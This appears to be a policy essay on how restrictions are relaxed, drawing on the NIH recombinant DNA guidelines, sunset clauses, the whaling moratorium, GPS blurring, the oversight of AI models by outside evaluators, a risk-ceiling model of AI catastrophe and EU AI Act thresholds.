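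Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the guidelines NIH issued on 23 June 1976, which prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to levels of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, equivalent to an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment started at EK1, which used K-12, a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. EK2 and EK3 required modified bacteria that were much less likely to survive an escape, and researchers had to submit data to prove this.

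The guidelines bound scientists with NIH funding. Other federal agencies adopted them, and most companies chose to follow them.

NIH said it would revise its recombinant DNA guidelines often but set no procedure for doing so. Donald Fredrickson, its director at the time, thought they clearly needed revision within six months. They hardly changed for two and a half years, as he recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*.

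The main evidence for loosening the rules came from a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Experts there agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote the first rules had not consulted more infectious disease specialists, who could have told them how unlikely an epidemic was.

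The RAC proposed looser rules that September. NIH then held a hearing and consulted experts on viruses and plant diseases. It published a new draft in July 1978, received 170 responses and attended a second hearing, run by its parent department. It issued the revised guidelines on 22 December 1978, and by Fredrickson's account they took effect on 2 January 1979.

The revision included a procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose a change. NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before a RAC meeting, where the committee discussed it and voted in public. The NIH director then made the final decision. Talbot reports that NIH went on to change the guidelines about every three months. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for Congress, lists the main steps.

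| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for experiments in general; some low-risk classes exempt |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for some work with K-12, the host in about 80 percent of studies; many researchers now notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for more kinds of host cell; further changes to notification |
| July 1981 | Work with K-12 and a few other hosts exempt |
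| April 1982 | A further revision keeps the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and keeps prior review for certain experiments |

The committee's membership changed along with the rules. It began with 14 scientists and added a professor of government and a bioethicist in 1976. After the 1978 revision it had 25 voting members, and at least six had knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. The secretary of the parent department took over appointments from the NIH director. Fredrickson had doubts about the lay members but came to think they reduced political tension, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

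Critics attacked the arrangement from both sides. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought NIH had an irreconcilable conflict of interest because it funded most of the research it regulated. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant research, and another lawsuit was filed to block a study that would have measured the risk. Maxine Singer, one of the scientists who had first urged caution, complained by early 1979 that NIH was loosening the rules too slowly.

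In April 1981 two scientists, including the Nobel laureate David Baltimore, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code. The RAC published a version of the proposal for comment, but in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for the alternative that kept the guidelines mandatory. So a committee with many members from the field it oversaw was willing to loosen the rules repeatedly, but not to make them voluntary.

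LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the RAC, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most. He blames the delay more on the lack of a procedure for revising the rules than on the strictness of the first rules. He also thinks that having NIH both fund and regulate research worked reasonably well, partly because scientists who broke the rules could lose their grants. NIH imposed such penalties on Martin Cline, who in 1980 had tried to treat two patients with recombinant DNA without authorisation. Even so, Walters would separate funding from regulation in future.

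The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) had an easier job than an AI reviewer would. Nearly all the evidence pointed the same way, and by 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. The case shows that a committee can loosen rules when a feared danger fails to appear, but not whether the RAC would have resisted pressure from other scientists if the evidence had been mixed. Unlike many of those scientists, large AI companies don't depend on government grants, so a reviewer would need some other way to make them comply.

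### What AI reviewers could do in 2026

None of the main outside bodies that examined AI models in 2026 had a role like the RAC's in a formal procedure for loosening restrictions.

| Body | What it may see | What it decides | Power over relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models that developers share by agreement | Its own technical findings | None of its own; it can advise the Commerce Department |
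| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers share by agreement | Its own technical findings | None |
| EU scientific panel | Information that the Commission obtains from developers | Whether to alert the Commission to a risk | Advice only; the Commission decides |
| Auditors under state bills | What the law or the audit contract opens to them | Whether a developer meets a standard | None, unless another rule makes their finding a condition |
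| Embedded evaluators | Much of what an employee sees, on terms agreed with the company | Their own findings | None; the company decides |

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and has no licensing power. Its opinion can still matter, as the department lifted its restrictions after CAISI supported Anthropic's repair to Fable 5's safeguards. A Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint complained that the terms of that deal were largely secret. She suggested that the United States send its leading models for testing to the British institute, which has more money and engineers. She argued that companies would then have less reason to seek favour with their own government. The British institute is not a regulator either, so US officials would still have to act on its results.

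The EU panel consists of independent experts who advise the Commission under the AI Act. It can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can then investigate, and it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. The panel can also advise on how to classify models, but the Act provides no similar alert for restrictions that are no longer needed.

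The state bills would create a market for private auditors. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers, who would then be better protected against lawsuits over harm. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would make auditors enrol with the state and give people a way to report misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on outside audits. A favourable audit might persuade a regulator to loosen a restriction, but suppliers couldn't count on that unless the law required it.

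Embedded evaluators get the closest view because they can watch a model during training and question the staff, whereas an ordinary tester may see only the finished product. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside reviewers permanent access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI soon matched the pledge. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that the reviewers would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow.

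Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there was no settled way to fund them. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter in which evaluators set out minimum conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. The letter also opposes other significant commercial ties between evaluators and the companies they assess.

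Control over publication was still in dispute in October. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this was not true of all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before reached their own conclusions and decided what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports but would redact confidential information.

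The companies have a real reason to keep some details secret. In November, METR published a review of how fast Anthropic was developing AI, based on internal data and interviews. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR had reached its conclusions independently but admitted, "We redacted a lot", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the redacted details would have shown competitors how to go faster. A regulator could require an unredacted copy to check the conclusions without making those details public.

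### Capture, expertise and disagreement

A reviewer that takes no money from a developer can still lose its independence if it relies on the developer for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood stood by the findings of their Hugging Face report, but acknowledged that they drafted and redacted it partly with the worry that it might deter developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. A legal right of access would remove much of this worry, because a developer could no longer respond to a harsh report by refusing access the next time.

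Few people can do this work, and strict conflict-of-interest rules make the shortage worse. Most evaluators belong to small nonprofits, and many others with the right skills work for the developers. One measure under discussion in October would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but divide a small group of experts even further.

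The experts' evaluation methods are also weak. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well. Results are less reliable for groups of agents than for single models. A reviewer may therefore have to report that it can't tell whether the condition is met, and the rule should specify what happens then.

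Another objection is democratic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race. Replacing company executives with outside experts answers only part of this objection, because the experts are also unelected.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a six-month halt to the more dangerous recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT, and appointed a review board that included a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, a nurse and a social worker. None of them knew anything about the technique beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed. Lay people can evidently reach a sensible decision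 on a technical subject if they have enough time, but a board like this would struggle to review a new AI model every few weeks.

Experts may also disagree so much that the outcome depends on how their judgments are combined. Suppose three reviewers put the chance of inadequate defences at 1, 4 and 30 percent. Their average is about 12 percent, which is above the 5 percent threshold, so the restriction stays. A majority vote would lift it, because two of the three estimates are below the threshold. A legislature should choose between these methods before it knows which one favours its preferred result. Averaging is better when a minority may have noticed a serious danger that the others missed, but it lets one very pessimistic member block relaxation indefinitely.

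Finke expects the same difficulty among states, so he would have a new international organisation propose the conditions for raising a cap on training but let the states accept or reject them. If unanimous agreement seems too unlikely, he suggests naming in advance a smaller group of states whose approval would be enough.

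## Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Legislators often put a date in a rule so that a reviewer, regulator or group of states cannot keep a restriction in place just by never deciding. The date's effect depends on what happens if nobody has decided by then.

### What happens on the date

In the vetted-access example, the legislature could write any of these clauses:

- *Sunset clause.* The rule lapses on 1 January 2030 unless the legislature votes to renew it.
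- *Compulsory review.* The regulator must review the rule and publish a report by 1 January 2030.
- *Review with a default.* The regulator must decide by 1 January 2030 whether defences are adequate. If it has not decided by then, the rule ends (or, in another version, continues for two more years).

Under a sunset clause, a restriction expires unless its supporters win a majority for it again. A compulsory review only requires someone to examine the evidence, so a regulator can comply by publishing a report and changing nothing. The AI Act's periodic reviews under Article 112 are mostly of this type. In a review with a default, the drafter specifies in advance what happens if the regulator doesn't act.

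The European Commission's power to amend parts of the AI Act renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires the Commission to report on the power at least nine months before the five-year term ends. That gives the Parliament and the Council about six months to read the report before the deadline to object.

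Whether a restriction should end by default if nobody acts depends partly on how likely its condition is to be met by the expiry date. In the vetted-access example, lifting the restriction is worth 6 units on average if suppliers have made their repairs and −30 if they have not. If nobody looks at the evidence, lifting it is better than keeping it only when the chance that suppliers have made the repairs is above 30/36, or about 83 percent.

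That favours letting the rule continue, but the default also affects how often the regulator stays silent. Suppose the repairs are as likely as not to be ready, and a regulator that acts always decides correctly. If silence keeps the rule and the regulator fails to act 30 percent of the time, society gains 2.1 units on average. If silence ends the rule, the average gain is

3 − 15*s*,

where *s* is the chance of silence. Ending the rule by default therefore does better only if the threat of a lapse cuts that chance from 30 percent to below 6 percent. A well-staffed regulator might manage this, but a divided legislature probably would not.

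### Temporary laws in practice

Jacob Gersen, an American legal scholar, defended expiry dates in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). He argued for a presumption in favour of temporary laws when a legislature responds to a newly recognised risk, because it knows little at first and can use what it learns when it votes again. A temporary law is also easier to pass, since its opponents concede less. But its supporters have to win a second time, so a later legislature gains some of the power over the policy.

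Sofia Ranchordás compared sunset clauses with experimental laws in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). An experimental law applies to a limited group for a limited time, so that the legislature can see its effects before extending it to everyone. She thinks that both devices can help the law keep up with new technology, but that an expiry date does little good without a serious evaluation before it.

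Some expiry dates do end laws. In September 1994, the US Congress passed a ten-year ban on the manufacture and sale to civilians of many semi-automatic weapons. In March 2004, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add an extension of the ban to another bill, but then rejected that bill, and the House never voted on an extension. The ban lapsed that September, even though most senators had voted to extend it.

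Security laws have more often outlasted their expiry dates. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance provisions an expiry date at the end of 2005, and in March 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two, with a brief gap in 2015, until they lapsed in March 2020. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act after the 1974 Birmingham bombings and renewed or re-enacted its powers for 26 years, until a permanent law replaced them.

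Fear of blame would produce this pattern, because legislators are as exposed to blame as regulators are. A vetted-access rule is also a security measure, so it would probably be renewed unless the developer and its would-be customers organised against it.

Interest groups also know when to lobby if a rule has an expiry date. Congress created a tax credit for corporate research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Rebecca Kysar, a tax scholar, argued in 2006 that expiring tax provisions bring lobbyists back as each date approaches and let legislators collect campaign contributions from the same companies repeatedly. Total lobbying spending does not necessarily rise, because a company should pay less for a two-year benefit than for a permanent one. But groups that can afford to keep lobbying have an advantage. In the vetted-access example, these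 would be the developer, which wants the rule to lapse, and the security firms that already have access and want the rule renewed.

Too many expiry dates can turn renewal into a formality. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about 35 other states had followed by the early 1980s. The reviews took up a lot of legislators' time and ended few important agencies. About a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws by 1990. A legislature that put separate expiry dates on twenty AI rules might well tire of the reviews too.

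An expiry date alone does not give suppliers a reason to pay for repairs. If the rule is certain to lapse in 2030, or if everyone expects routine renewal, repairs do not change the chance that it lapses. The date helps only if repairs would influence the renewal vote enough to change that chance by more than the suppliers' 60-point threshold.

### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets catch limits under a 1946 treaty. In July 1982 it voted, by 25 to 7 with 5 abstentions, to set the limits for all commercial whaling to zero from the 1985/86 season. The decision also required a comprehensive assessment of its effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest, after which the IWC would consider changing the zero limits.

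By 1990 the IWC's scientists had assessed only some of the stocks, and the limits stayed at zero. The scientists then designed a cautious formula for safe catches, which allows no whaling of a population below 54 percent of its original size. In 1993 the IWC declined to adopt the formula despite its Scientific Committee's unanimous recommendation, and the committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The IWC accepted the formula in 1994 but refused to use it until members also agreed on an inspection system. Talks on inspection had stalled by 2006, and the moratorium is still in force.

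Some countries avoided being bound by the moratorium. Norway had formally objected to the 1982 decision, so it was not bound and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the IWC and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium. In September 2018, Japan proposed allowing some commercial whaling again and lost by 41 votes to 27. It left the IWC the next year and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

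The 1982 text required the IWC to carry out an assessment and consider changes, which it could do without lifting the moratorium. Changing the limits takes three-quarters of the votes cast, so slightly more than a quarter can keep the moratorium in place. Under a sunset clause with the same voting rule, renewing the moratorium would have required a three-quarters majority. The 41 votes against Japan's proposal were 60 percent of the total, too few to renew it. This comparison is rough, because the proposal included other changes and members might have voted differently under another rule.

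Members also disagreed about what the moratorium was for. An assessment can show that a population has recovered, but some governments, such as Australia's, opposed commercial whaling on principle, so no assessment result could have settled the dispute.

### The blurring of GPS

The United States built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its armed forces and made the civilian signal less accurate so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons. This feature, called *Selective Availability*, meant a civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres.

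In March 1996, President Clinton approved a policy stating that the United States intended to stop blurring civilian GPS signals within a decade, while giving the armed forces enough time and money to prepare. From 2000 onwards, the president would decide each year whether to continue the blurring.

Clinton ended the blurring on 1 May 2000, in the first year that the policy required a decision. He said that the defence secretary had recommended this and that the armed forces had shown they could deny GPS signals to a particular region when national security required it. In September 2007, the government announced that it would buy the next generation of satellites without the feature. A later president could have ordered operators to switch the blurring back on, but this would no longer be possible once the new satellites had replaced the older ones.

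### Why only one of them ended

| | Whaling moratorium | Selective Availability |
|---|---|---|
| What the text required | An assessment by 1990, then consideration of changes | A decision every year from 2000 |
| Stated destination | None | An end within a decade |
| Who could end the restriction | Three-quarters of voting members | The president |
| If nobody acted | Catch limits stayed at zero | The blurring continued |
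| Who wanted it to end | A few whaling countries | Many American companies and civilian agencies |

Neither restriction would have ended automatically, so the default cannot explain why the outcomes differed. One difference is that the GPS policy said the blurring would end by 2006. An official who wanted to keep it after that would have had to argue against a published policy, whereas an IWC member could vote for zero limits every year without contradicting the 1982 text. The president also had to make a decision every year and so could not avoid the question for long. But the president could decide alone, while the IWC would still have needed a three-quarters vote even if its text had said the zero limits would end.

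Politics probably mattered more than how the 1996 promise was drafted. By 2000 the blurring protected very little, because the US Coast Guard was broadcasting corrections that let civilian users near the coast recover most of the lost accuracy. American companies were selling GPS receivers around the world, and the European Union was planning a rival system. In 1995 a National Research Council committee had recommended switching the feature off, so the blurring might have ended at about the same time without the promise. The promise may have given the armed forces a deadline to develop a substitute, after which they no longer had much reason to object.

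Many companies would gain from the end of the vetted-access rule, as in the GPS case, and some people may never accept any level of risk, as in the whaling case. A legislature could follow the GPS policy by stating when it intends the rule to end and paying the security agencies to prepare for that date, for instance by finding ways to cut off abusive users quickly.

### Fixing the date or fixing the risk

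The GPS policy promised to end the restriction within a decade and to give the armed forces time to prepare. If the forces had needed fifteen years, the president would have had to break one of those promises. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can safely make both kinds of promise about AI.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an AI developer whose computing power keeps growing. The developer divides this computing power among paying customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. A regulator promises a *risk ceiling*, which caps the monthly risk of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. It also promises a *development deadline*, which limits how many months late any level of capability may arrive, because a rival could otherwise overtake the developer. The regulator must make both promises without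 knowing how productive safety research is.

In the model, the hazard at any moment is

(*h* + *kv*) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the danger of operating the current model, *k* is the danger of each step towards a stronger one, *v* is the speed of those steps, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard.

In Gan's numerical scenario, operating the final model without safety knowledge would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, or a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. The hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate, not a probability. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or a 4.8 percent chance. Safety knowledge must therefore cut the hazard by a factor of about 57, which requires *S* to reach about 4.05, the natural logarithm of that factor.

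If the developer puts all its computing power into safety research, *S* grows by at most 0.236 a month at the productivity that Gan fitted to the scenario. Reaching 4.05 then takes at least 17.2 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so the developer has 30 months. If safety research is only *a* times as productive as the fitted value, the minimum time is 17.2/*a* months, and keeping both promises requires

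17.2/*a* ≤ 30, so *a* ≥ 0.57.

The same formula shows what the regulator gives up by insisting on one promise when research turns out worse than expected. The last column includes only the danger of operating the final model.

| Productivity, relative to the fitted value | Least time needed to reach the ceiling | Lowest possible monthly hazard after 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months | 0.002 |
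| 0.75 | 23 months | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 34 months | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 69 months | 0.48 |

If productivity is half the fitted value, a regulator that keeps to the hazard ceiling misses the deadline by at least four months. If it meets the deadline instead, the hazard is at least 1.7 times the ceiling.

A productivity of 0.57 is necessary but not sufficient. The calculation assumes that the developer spends every month and all its computing power on safety research, which would leave nothing for building the model. It also omits the danger of the steps. Gan therefore looks for a feasible plan, in which the developer spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 percent, and the rest goes to safety research.

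This plan meets both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of that value, the model does not show whether any plan would work. At 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario at the fitted productivity. Customers get no service for 30 months, which a company would find very hard to accept.

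All these numbers depend on assumed inputs. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the 12-month allowance come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That group judged that a system of safety cases would lower the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause and derives the fitted productivity from it. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Gan also assumes that outside assessors can measure the hazard, that the developer obeys, and that what researchers learn from early models still protects later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost by the final model, the year-late plan needs more than the fitted productivity.

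Gan notes that other forecasters put the chance of catastrophe much lower. Their lower estimates do not change the 0.57, because he sets the ceiling in proportion to the danger. If a regulator instead kept the ceiling fixed at 0.0492, its promises would be easier to keep if the danger were smaller.

A more basic problem is that a monthly ceiling limits total risk less than it seems to. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. The plans that Gan examines do much better because they stay well below the ceiling most of the time, but the ceiling does not require this.

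Rules that fix how a developer divides its computing power have the opposite effect from a ceiling. A 12-month pause delays development by the same amount however well safety research goes, so the risk depends on how productive that research is. Under the ceiling, the delay depends on it instead, growing from 12 months if safety research is as productive as the fitted value to 25 months at half that productivity and 52 at a quarter. Fixing a slower schedule can even do harm. If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in the scenario, because the developer operates each dangerous model for longer.

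A sunset clause sets the date when a restriction ends, and a safety criterion sets how much risk is acceptable when it ends. A drafter who wants both has to say which takes priority if they conflict. If the vetted-access rule ends in 2030 or when defences are adequate, "whichever comes first", it could end before defences are adequate. With "whichever comes later", it could last indefinitely. Promising adequate defences by 2030 makes sense only if the regulator has good evidence that suppliers can repair software fast enough.

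### How the EU chose fixed dates

When the European Union postponed part of the AI Act, legislators had to decide whether the duties would start on a set date or once a state of readiness was reached. Deciding when duties end involves a similar choice.

Duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education or employment, were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for systems built into regulated products. The duties include requirements on documentation, data quality and human oversight. By late 2025, the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

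The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal published on 19 November, would start the duties six months after the Commission decided that adequate standards, guidelines or other support were available, or twelve months after for systems in products. It would also set a final date, so that the duties would apply even if the support never arrived.

The Council of the EU's December discussion paper, *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025), gives those final dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in products. It asks member states whether they support the Commission's mechanism, want a stronger role in judging readiness, or prefer a timeline that does not depend on readiness.

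In March 2026, the Council and the Parliament both chose fixed dates, according to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation they adopted on 8 July contains the same two dates and no readiness trigger. It entered into force on 27 July, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records, six days before the first duties would have started.

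Recital 40 of the regulation says the original date was no longer justified because complying without standards, guidance and national authorities would have cost so much more. It does not explain why the legislators dropped the trigger. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the Council said that the two institutions gave the matter priority because the August date was close, and agreed on a fixed timeline. The approaching date explains why they hurried better than it explains why they chose a fixed timeline. The legislators probably wanted certainty. Under the Commission's plan, a company could not have known its deadline until the Commission decided, and might then have had only six months to comply.

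The fixed dates are the latest that the Commission's proposal would have allowed, so dropping the trigger removed only the possibility of an earlier start. Under the proposal, the duties for stand-alone systems would have started sooner if the Commission had declared the support ready before 2 June 2027. The fixed dates delay the original Act's duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for systems in products.

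The new deadlines will apply even if the standards are late again, unless legislators pass another postponement. Companies have already seen them do this once, days before the deadline. A company that spent heavily to be ready for August 2026 gained less than it expected, while a competitor that waited saved money. Some companies may now wait again and count on another postponement, much as the builders in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example counted on the government to protect them. Their lack of preparation would then become an argument for more delay.

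Some effects of the postponement may also outlast the new dates. The Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. According to the European Parliament and Council, lawfully selling a single unit before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. The postponement therefore gives developers of stand-alone systems 16 more months to qualify for this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but a private buyer could keep using an exempt system as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

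## Delegated power to move a threshold

The EU's legislators took nearly eight months to pass the Digital Omnibus, which is quick for an EU law. For some other changes to the AI Act, they allowed a shorter route called a *delegated act*, which lets the European Commission amend a non-essential part of a law unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission's *Scope and objectives* presents this as a way to keep the Act "easy and quick to adapt".

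Numerical thresholds are good candidates for delegation because they go out of date faster than a legislature can pass laws to correct them. The negotiators settled on the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023, when developers had trained only a handful of models that large, and by mid-2025 there were dozens.

Delegation makes mistakes easier to correct, but an agency that can easily change a threshold isn't firmly committed to it. In the vetted-access example, suppliers pay for repairs only if these raise the chance of release by more than 60 percentage points. Suppose the rule covers models above a certain capability score, and suppliers see a 50 percent chance that the regulator will soon raise that threshold enough to free the model without repairs. Even if repairs made release certain, they would add only 50 percentage points, so suppliers wouldn't pay. They also wouldn't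 pay if they expected the regulator to lower the threshold after the repairs and restrict the model again.

### The compute threshold in the AI Act

Developers of models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, unless they rebut the presumption. Raising the threshold therefore loosens the rules for every model between the old level and the new one.

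Under Article 51(3), the European Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. "Shall" creates a duty, but the Commission judges when an amendment is necessary, and the article sets no deadline. The same test applies to raising the threshold and to lowering it.

The article names two developments that might justify changing the threshold, and they can support opposite changes. Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more developers afford large training runs, which is a reason to raise it if the class is meant only for the most advanced models.

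The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure for changing the number. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council. Each then has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. It can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

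Under the EU's treaties, objecting to a new threshold requires a majority of all members of the Parliament, at present 361 of 720, or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. If 340 members of the Parliament voted against the threshold and 250 voted for it, it would still take effect unless the Council objected.

The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, without waiting for the five-year term to end. But revocation leaves existing delegated acts in force. If the Commission had raised the threshold too far, revoking its power would also remove the quickest way to lower the threshold again.

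### Different tests for loosening and tightening

The Act is stricter about loosening the list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) sets out the tests in Article 7. To add a use, the Commission must show that the use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as employment or education, and poses at least as much risk as uses already on the list. To remove a use, it must show that the risk is no longer high and that removal would not reduce overall protection.

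The second part of the removal test is hard to meet. Taking a use off the list removes duties meant to protect people, so overall protection stays the same only if those duties achieved nothing or another law provides the same protection. Some uses may therefore have to stay on the list even though they would be too safe to add today.

Article 6 also treats loosening and tightening differently. It exempts some systems from the high-risk duties even though their use is on the list, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. With concrete and reliable evidence, the Commission *may* add a new ground for exemption, but it *must* delete one if this is necessary to maintain protection.

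The Omnibus added a power that, unusually, comes with a deadline. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties may be limited for AI systems in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as toys and lifts. According to a recital, the aim is to avoid overlapping requirements for companies.

| Change | Direction | Who makes it | Test | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the compute threshold | Loosens | Commission | Necessary to reflect the state of the art | None |
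| Lower the compute threshold | Tightens | Commission | The same | None |
| Add a high-risk use | Tightens | Commission | In a listed area, with risk at least equal to existing entries | None |
| Remove a high-risk use | Loosens | Commission | No longer high risk, and no loss of overall protection | None |
| Limit duplicate duties for some products | Loosens | Commission | Another EU law protects people at least as well, and no loss of overall protection | 2 August 2027 |
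| Change the list of banned practices | Either | Parliament and Council, by a new law | Their own judgement | None |

A deadline matters because somebody can enforce it. An EU law on biocides required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the date, Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017. That was slow, but a government that sued over the compute threshold, which has no deadline, would first have to prove that a change had become "necessary".

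### What the yearly review examines

Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to assess every year whether to amend the high-risk list and the banned practices. It doesn't require a separate review of the compute threshold. The general evaluation of the Act could cover the threshold, but the first one isn't due until August 2029.

The Commission adopted its first yearly report on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force, and proposed no change to the high-risk list. It had consulted member states, received 547 responses from companies and others, and examined a database of 3,791 reported AI incidents. Many governments thought it was too early to amend the list because the high-risk duties did not yet apply.

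This kind of evidence is more useful for tightening restrictions than for loosening them. A series of incidents can show that an unlisted use is dangerous, but a lack of incidents once the duties apply may mean only that the duties work. Most respondents did not support removing any use, but that is also weak evidence, because the Commission counted everyone who left the question about the list blank as satisfied with it. A review meant to find uses to remove would have to examine what each duty costs and what harm it prevents.

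### An update that did not come

The threshold has not been amended, despite plenty of attention. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments that September.

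In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission had given lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which it uses when it designates a model itself.

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update by April. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months, and noted that the rules would become enforceable in August. In July the Omnibus amended dozens of provisions, but not Article 51. Because of the objection period, the Commission would normally have had to adopt a new threshold by early September for it to apply in December 2026, and it does not appear to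 have done so.

The Commission may have good reasons to wait. Governments can ask for an "update" to help their own companies, while researchers can ask for one to get a better measure of risk. But while the Commission waits, a developer planning a model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP doesn't know whether the extra duties will apply, and may put off preparing for them in the hope of a higher threshold.

### How many models are above it

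The most careful public count is *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. In mid-2025 it listed 33 publicly disclosed models that Epoch AI estimated had used at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that Epoch AI thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out. The number is certainly higher now. The count covers models worldwide, some of which may not be on the EU market.

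Epoch estimated many of the figures because developers often don't publish them. It rated its estimate as high-precision for only 9 of the 33 models. For several others, it estimated computation from the models' scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried this method on models whose computation was known, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 made this way is therefore weak evidence of which side of the threshold a model is on.

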